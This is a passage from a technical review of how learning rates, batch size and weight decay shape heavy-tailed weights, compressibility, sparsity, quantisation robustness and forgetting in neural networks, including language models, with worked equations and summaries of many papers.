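Large learning rates also improve accuracy on datasets without a deliberately added shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues suggest this is partly because networks trained with them rely less on hidden shortcuts. They estimated how much each pixel contributed to a prediction on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that networks trained with large learning rates relied less on the background. This fits their explanation, but a network that classifies better for some other reason might also rely less on the background.

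The accuracy benefit of a large learning rate appears early. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a rate that started at η = 0.1 and fell to 0.001 by step 1,000, after two passes through the data, was almost as accurate as one kept at 0.1 throughout. In the DenseNet experiments, however, activations kept getting sparser for as long as the learning rate stayed high. An engineer who wants sparsity may therefore need to keep the rate high for longer than one who only wants accuracy.

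### The heavy-tail explanation

Confident mistakes explain robustness but not why pruning does so little damage. To explain the effect of pruning, Barsbey and colleagues point to an older idea, that SGD with a large learning rate produces a few very large weights and many small ones. *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea.

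A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls only as a power, x^(−α). A smaller tail index α means more extreme values, and below 2 the variance is infinite. SGD can produce such a distribution because a chance run of steps with a large factor 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature on the current batch, can carry a weight far from the minimum. If the gradients also keep the weight moving at the minimum, α for a single weight solves

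$$\mathbb E\,\lvert 1-\eta h\rvert^{\alpha}=1$$

In the earlier example, h is 1 or 9 with equal probability. α is about 3 at η = 0.24 and 1 at η = 0.25, so a small increase in the learning rate makes the tail much heavier.

Heavy-tailed weights are easy to prune because a few of them are much larger than the rest. For α = 1, if 10,000 weights are sorted from largest to smallest, their sizes are roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The largest 1% then account for 99% of the sum of squares, compared with about 8% for normally distributed weights. Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues proved that if the weights in each layer are independent and heavy-tailed, the relative error from pruning weights, neurons or singular values shrinks to zero as the network grows. They did not prove that SGD produces such weights in a deep network.

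To test the idea, they trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without any explicit penalty or momentum. A higher η/B gave a lower estimated α, and networks with a lower α kept more accuracy when small weights or singular values were removed. Removing whole neurons from fully connected networks worked poorly, although the theorem covers it. The experiment used only two batch sizes, 50 and 100, so it is mainly evidence about the learning rate. In one convolutional layer they examined closely, α was about 1.95. This is close to 2, the value for a normal distribution, so the theorem would probably guarantee strong compression only if the layer were enormous.

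### Later work on heavy tails and compression

Lehman Pavasovic, Durmus and Simsekli (2023), in *Approximate Heavy Tails in Offline (Multi-Pass) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that the earlier proofs of heavy tails assume an unlimited supply of new examples. They proved that with a finite training set the tails are only approximately heavy, though the approximation improves as the dataset grows.

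Wan, Barsbey and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD*, call the assumptions behind the earlier compression results "unverifiable". They avoid these assumptions by adding heavy-tailed noise to the weights at every step. They proved that this makes the weights of a network with one hidden layer compressible if the layer is wide enough and the learning rate small enough. In their experiments, the added noise slightly worsened training and test error. The user can set the noise level, but the guarantee covers only the added noise, not ordinary minibatch noise.

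Heavy-tailed spectra in weight matrices, a related effect in which a few directions dominate, may not require gradient noise. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which large full-batch steps of GD or Adam also produced them. This doesn't refute the 2021 explanation, because *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) notes that such spectra can result from strong correlations between weights as well as from heavy-tailed individual weights.

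In a small network trained on modular addition, both gradient noise and weight decay affected compressibility. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that training with batches of 64 could produce an unusually compressible network, but batches of 200 did not. With stronger weight decay and small initial weights, the network kept 95% accuracy with only 5% of its weights.

Large learning rates also help with quantisation, which compresses a network by storing its weights with fewer bits. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) trained small language models at several peak learning rates. At a similar validation loss, a model trained at 0.003 degraded less when quantised to 3 or 4 bits than one trained at 0.001. Stronger weight decay also helped, but less. Catalan-Tatjer et al. link the benefit to flatter solutions, which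 tolerate small changes to every weight, so it need not involve sparsity.

### Compression and adversarial attacks

A network that is robust to shortcuts can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input chosen to make the network fail. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks with a few dominant neurons or singular values are easier to attack. An attacker can aim the change along a dominant direction, where the network amplifies it. A penalty on groups of weights caused this weakness in fully connected networks, ResNets and transformers, and the weakness persisted even when training included attacked images.

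The theory implies that the weakness does not depend on how the network became compressible. In a small test on handwritten digits, raising the learning rate at first improved resistance to attacks, but the benefit quickly disappeared once the weights became concentrated in fewer neurons. In a separate test, adding an L1 penalty on individual weights offset the harm from this concentration, but not the harm from low rank. A user can choose that combination of penalties directly, whereas a learning rate changes several kinds of compressibility at once.

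## Language models and other training that sees each example once

Language models usually see each piece of text about once during training. The standard argument for gradient noise, that it affects which interpolator training reaches, doesn't apply directly, because in one-pass training every batch is new and there is no fixed set of examples to fit. Text is also partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss on new text to zero.

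When training sees each example once, each batch gradient estimates the gradient of the loss on new data, which is the loss that training is meant to lower. Noise makes that estimate worse, and there is little overfitting for it to prevent. Noise could still affect sparsity. Networks with different numbers of active neurons can compute the same function, and the noise never fades because the errors never reach zero. The noise might therefore remove or merge redundant neurons without changing the loss, and an experiment that measures only the loss would not detect this.

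### Do noisy and less noisy runs follow the same path?

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared repeated and one-pass training on the same tasks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10. They also trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text. For repeated training, they used only 50,000 of the images and about 100 million tokens of the text.

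In repeated training, large batches did better at first but levelled off at a worse test loss than small ones. In one-pass training, large batches stayed ahead when compared at the same number of steps. But a batch of 512 uses eight times as much data per step as a batch of 64, and when Vyas and colleagues compared runs by the number of CIFAR-5m images used, larger batches did worse.

Noise could hold a run back by leading it to a different, worse solution, or by making it fluctuate around the same path. On a quadratic loss with noise of constant size, only the fluctuations occur. For the loss ½ax², each step gives

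$$x\leftarrow(1-\eta a)\,x-\eta\,\xi$$

The noise ξ averages to zero, so the average of x follows GD exactly. If ξ has variance σ² and the learning rate η is small, the fluctuations eventually add about ησ²/4 to the average loss. Making the batch eight times as large divides σ² by eight. The extra loss then falls to about an eighth of its previous value, which takes on the order of 1/(ηa) steps.

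If real networks behave like this, a noisy run should quickly catch up when the noise falls. Vyas and colleagues tested this by raising GPT-2-small's batch size from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that used batches of 512 throughout, shifted to a later step. The noisy run had progressed more slowly along what looked like the same path.

Similar loss curves can come from different functions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the models' predictions. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.2 apart. Soon after the switch, the distance between the formerly noisy model and a low-noise model with the same loss was about the same as the distance between two low-noise models with different random seeds. They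 call the models' shared route the "golden path".

The experiment is good evidence that batch noise did not lead these models to different functions, but it does not show whether the noise affected sparsity, because Vyas and colleagues did not count active neurons. They acknowledge that the weights do not follow one path in any simple sense, partly because of dead neurons. Their proof for the quadratic loss also assumes noise of constant size, so it does not cover the noise described in earlier sections, which removes neurons and shrinks with the weights.

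### What weight decay does in each kind of training

Vyas and colleagues found that a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss in one-pass training on CIFAR-5m, although the network was not overfitting. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) explains how weight decay can help both in one-pass training and in training that repeats examples, for different reasons.

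In repeated training, a classifier that gets every example right can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by making its weights larger. Weight decay limits this growth. Combined with a large learning rate, it produces loss stabilisation, so the gradient noise continues. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the average of the noisy weights then approaches a stationary point of

$$L+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\eta\,\sigma^2\,\lVert J\rVert^2$$

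where J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs and σ is a noise scale that rises with the training loss. In their ResNet-18 runs on Tiny ImageNet, combinations of learning rate and weight decay with the same product ηλ gave similar test errors. The error was lowest near ηλ = 0.005, while the Jacobian norm kept falling at higher values. Some runs ended with the same weight norm and training loss but different test errors, so the penalty on weight size could not explain the benefit by itself.

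In one-pass training on about 3.3 billion tokens, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a lower final training loss with weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 than with none. The gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without weight decay, so there was little overfitting to prevent. Weight decay helped by shrinking the weights, which raised the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖. Adam's steps have roughly the same length whatever the gradient's size, so they turn a short weight vector further than a long one. A step of length 1 at right angles to the weights turns a vector of length 100 by about 0.6 degrees and one of length 50 by about 1.1 degrees.

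To check this explanation, D'Angelo and colleagues removed weight decay and adjusted the learning rate at each step to match η/‖w‖ in the run with weight decay. In full precision, the loss followed that run's loss throughout training. With bfloat16, a less precise format common in language-model training, the matched runs diverged, so weight decay also helps keep training stable.

A higher effective learning rate has a cost as well as a benefit. For SGD on a linear least-squares problem, the excess loss after t steps is at most of order

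$$(1-\eta\mu)^t\,\lVert w_0-w_*\rVert^2+\eta\,\sigma^2$$

where μ is a lower bound on the curvature, w₀ is the starting point, w_* is the solution and σ² here bounds the variance of the gradient noise. A higher η shrinks the first term faster but increases the second. This matches the language-model runs, where weight decay gave a higher loss early on and a lower one after the learning rate had fallen. Noise was a cost in these runs, whereas in the ResNet runs it was the source of the benefit.

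Weight decay does not always help when a model sees each example once. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a standard language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for one pass over 96 billion tokens, converged faster without it. The two results may be compatible. If weight decay acts like a change to the learning-rate schedule, how much it helps depends on how good the schedule already is.

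### Small batches and adaptive optimisers

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. They tuned each of four optimisers separately at each batch size, and all four did best with the smallest batches. With sequences of 512 tokens, training takes about 1.2 million steps at a batch size of 1 but fewer than 300 at 4,096. The advantage could therefore come from taking more steps, so it doesn't show that noise leads to a better kind of solution.

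Marek and colleagues also found that small batches made plain SGD competitive with AdamW, though they measured loss and not sparsity. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, SGD with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with batches of 512, but they tried four learning rates for SGD and used standard settings for AdamW. In a 124-million-parameter model, where they tuned the learning rate of every optimiser, SGD was slightly worse.

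Marek and colleagues blame poor Adam settings for earlier reports that small batches do badly, including one by Vyas and colleagues. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Vyas and colleagues mostly compared runs after equal numbers of steps, and Marek and colleagues after equal numbers of tokens.

Adam also makes η/B a poor measure of noise, because it divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, which include the noise. Suppose a weight has an average gradient of 0.01 and batch noise of typical size 0.1. The table shows the effect, ignoring momentum, of making the batch four times as large, which halves the noise.

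| | Average movement per step | Random movement per step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, original batch | 0.01η | 0.1η |
| SGD, batch four times as large | 0.01η | 0.05η |
| Adam, original batch | about 0.1η | about η |
| Adam, batch four times as large | about 0.2η | about η |

Adam's random movement per step hardly changes, but Adam covers the same distance in half as many steps. Its total variance therefore halves, whereas under SGD the variance falls to a quarter. Adam's noise thus follows the square-root rule and depends on η/√B. If the average gradient is much larger than the noise, Adam's divisor barely changes with the batch size, and the noise depends on η/B again.

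Actual training may follow neither rule. The square-root rule would raise the learning rate 32-fold between batches of 1 and 1,024, but Marek and colleagues found that a factor of about 3 worked best. Adam's running average needs adjusting too. With the common setting β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's influence on the average halves every 13.5 steps, which is about 6,900 sequences at a batch size of 512 but fewer than 14 at a batch size of 1. Raising β₂ to 0.9999 at a batch size of 1 keeps the half-life in tokens about the same as at 512. An experiment that changes the batch size but not β₂ therefore also changes how much data Adam averages over.

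A single ratio may not be enough. Dang (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, analysed a noisy quadratic loss and found that the right rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size differs between directions in weight space, moving from square-root towards linear as a direction's curvature rises relative to its noise. In a language-model run, Dang made the batch 16 times as large partway through training, which left the model with a higher loss. Keeping small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of that gap over the next 8% of training. Keeping them in the same number of random directions barely helped.

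### Learning-rate decay, sharpness and fine-tuning

Most evidence on the learning rate in language models concerns sharpness. The threshold 2/η does not apply directly to these models, because they train on changing batches with adaptive optimisers, but lowering the learning rate seems to let sharpness rise. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated sharpness by adding small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), this estimate stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall.

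SmolLM3 also lost more of its earlier abilities during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, when it started from a checkpoint taken after the learning rate decayed. Rofin and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Without decay, the pretraining loss was higher than with the best decaying schedule, by 0.071 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.127 for an 8-billion-parameter one. After fine-tuning, the models trained without decay had average scores 0.3 and 1.1 points better, respectively, than the best results with decay. They also had flatter loss landscapes.

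*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the learning rate with SAM, an explicit sharpness penalty. The main model had 60 million parameters and trained on up to 192 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on computer code, SAM reduced the rise in pretraining loss from about 0.5 to 0.1 at the same fine-tuning loss. Higher peak learning rates also reduced this forgetting, even at ten times the rate that gave the best pretraining loss, as did decaying the learning rate over a shorter period. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best trade-off between the two losses after fine-tuning.

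The explicit penalty is easier to add late in training. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it with SAM on another 50 billion. Its benchmark average was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the standard recipe. SAM reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics problems by 31% and the performance lost when storing the weights in 4 bits by 40%, but it did not help after fine-tuning on music data. SAM roughly doubles the computation per step, so using it only in the final phase avoids most of the extra computation.

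None of these results shows that the models became sparser. The earlier theory is more likely to apply to fine-tuning, because it often uses a small dataset repeatedly. Rofin and colleagues started a diagonal linear network from "pretrained" coefficients and trained it on a task that needed only some of them. With a large learning rate, SGD removed many of the coefficients that the new task did not need, more than it did with a small rate. This made the network sparser but removed features that the old task used. In language models with about 1 billion parameters, higher learning rates during fine-tuning also caused more forgetting at the same training loss, but the researchers did not test whether sparsity was the reason.

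### Measurements of rank and sparsity

No study has shown that gradient noise makes large language models sparse. The closest measurements come from small models, or from larger ones in which nobody varied the noise.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final features into a score for each possible next token. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's singular values, scaled to sum to 1. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2.

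Smaller batches consistently gave a lower effective rank, as the noise explanation predicts. But for a fixed number of tokens, batches of 32 also take 16 times as many steps as batches of 512, so noise may not be the cause. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the rank of the final-layer features hardly changed with batch size. Less weight decay lowered the effective rank too, the opposite of what Galanti and colleagues found in image classifiers, so results on rank in one kind of network may not hold in the other.

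Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, did find lower-rank features with smaller batches in both vision transformers and language models, using the Muon optimiser. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1, so strong and weak features grow at similar speeds when there is no noise. With noise, the average update for a feature with gradient a is approximately

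$$\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{sign}(a+\xi)]=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\approx\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac a\sigma$$

for Gaussian noise of size σ much larger than a. With σ = 1, gradients of 0.2 and 0.1 give average updates of about 0.16 and 0.08, whereas without noise both would be 1. The stronger feature therefore grows first. In this theory noise delays weak features but doesn't remove them, so the low rank could be temporary. Plain gradient descent already learns strong features first without noise, so the effect depends on the optimiser. Jacobs and Burkholz derived it for linear networks with idealised noise. The exploratory result of Sanyal and colleagues, also with Muon, came from an image transformer.

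The nearest evidence on activation sparsity comes from *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Peng and colleagues trained the language model T5-Base on web text for 100,000 steps. On test data, 29.9% of the activations in its feed-forward layers were non-zero. Changes to the architecture lowered this to 18.0% and slightly improved the test loss. One change gave each token position its own trainable bias to strengthen gradient noise, but Peng and colleagues also changed the activation function and the normalisation layers. They did not vary the learning rate or batch size, so the experiment can't show how much of the sparsity came from noise.

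Peng and colleagues' theory links sparsity to flatness through the gradients of a ReLU layer's incoming weights. An inactive neuron contributes nothing, so the total squared gradient equals the number of active neurons times their average squared gradient. If the total is fixed, a larger average means fewer active neurons. This relation holds whatever caused the sparsity. Training could also lower the total by shrinking the gradients of active neurons. Peng and colleagues call their argument that noise favours sparsity a conjecture.

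*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that more than 70% of neurons were dead in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model. Szatkowski and colleagues note that activation sparsity also appears in modern language models trained without an explicit penalty to encourage it. To explain this, they cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose evidence comes from small networks and image classifiers, and earlier work by Peng and colleagues.

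The timing of neuron death also differs between the two settings. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, many of the 3,904 neurons in a ResNet-18 trained with Adam died, especially at high learning rates, and the number of inactive neurons jumped early in training. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024), very few neurons switched off during the first 8,000 steps, which included the highest learning rates. Many switched off afterwards, and some later became active again. The high learning rate could have had a delayed effect, but testing that would require transformer runs that differ only in their early learning rate.
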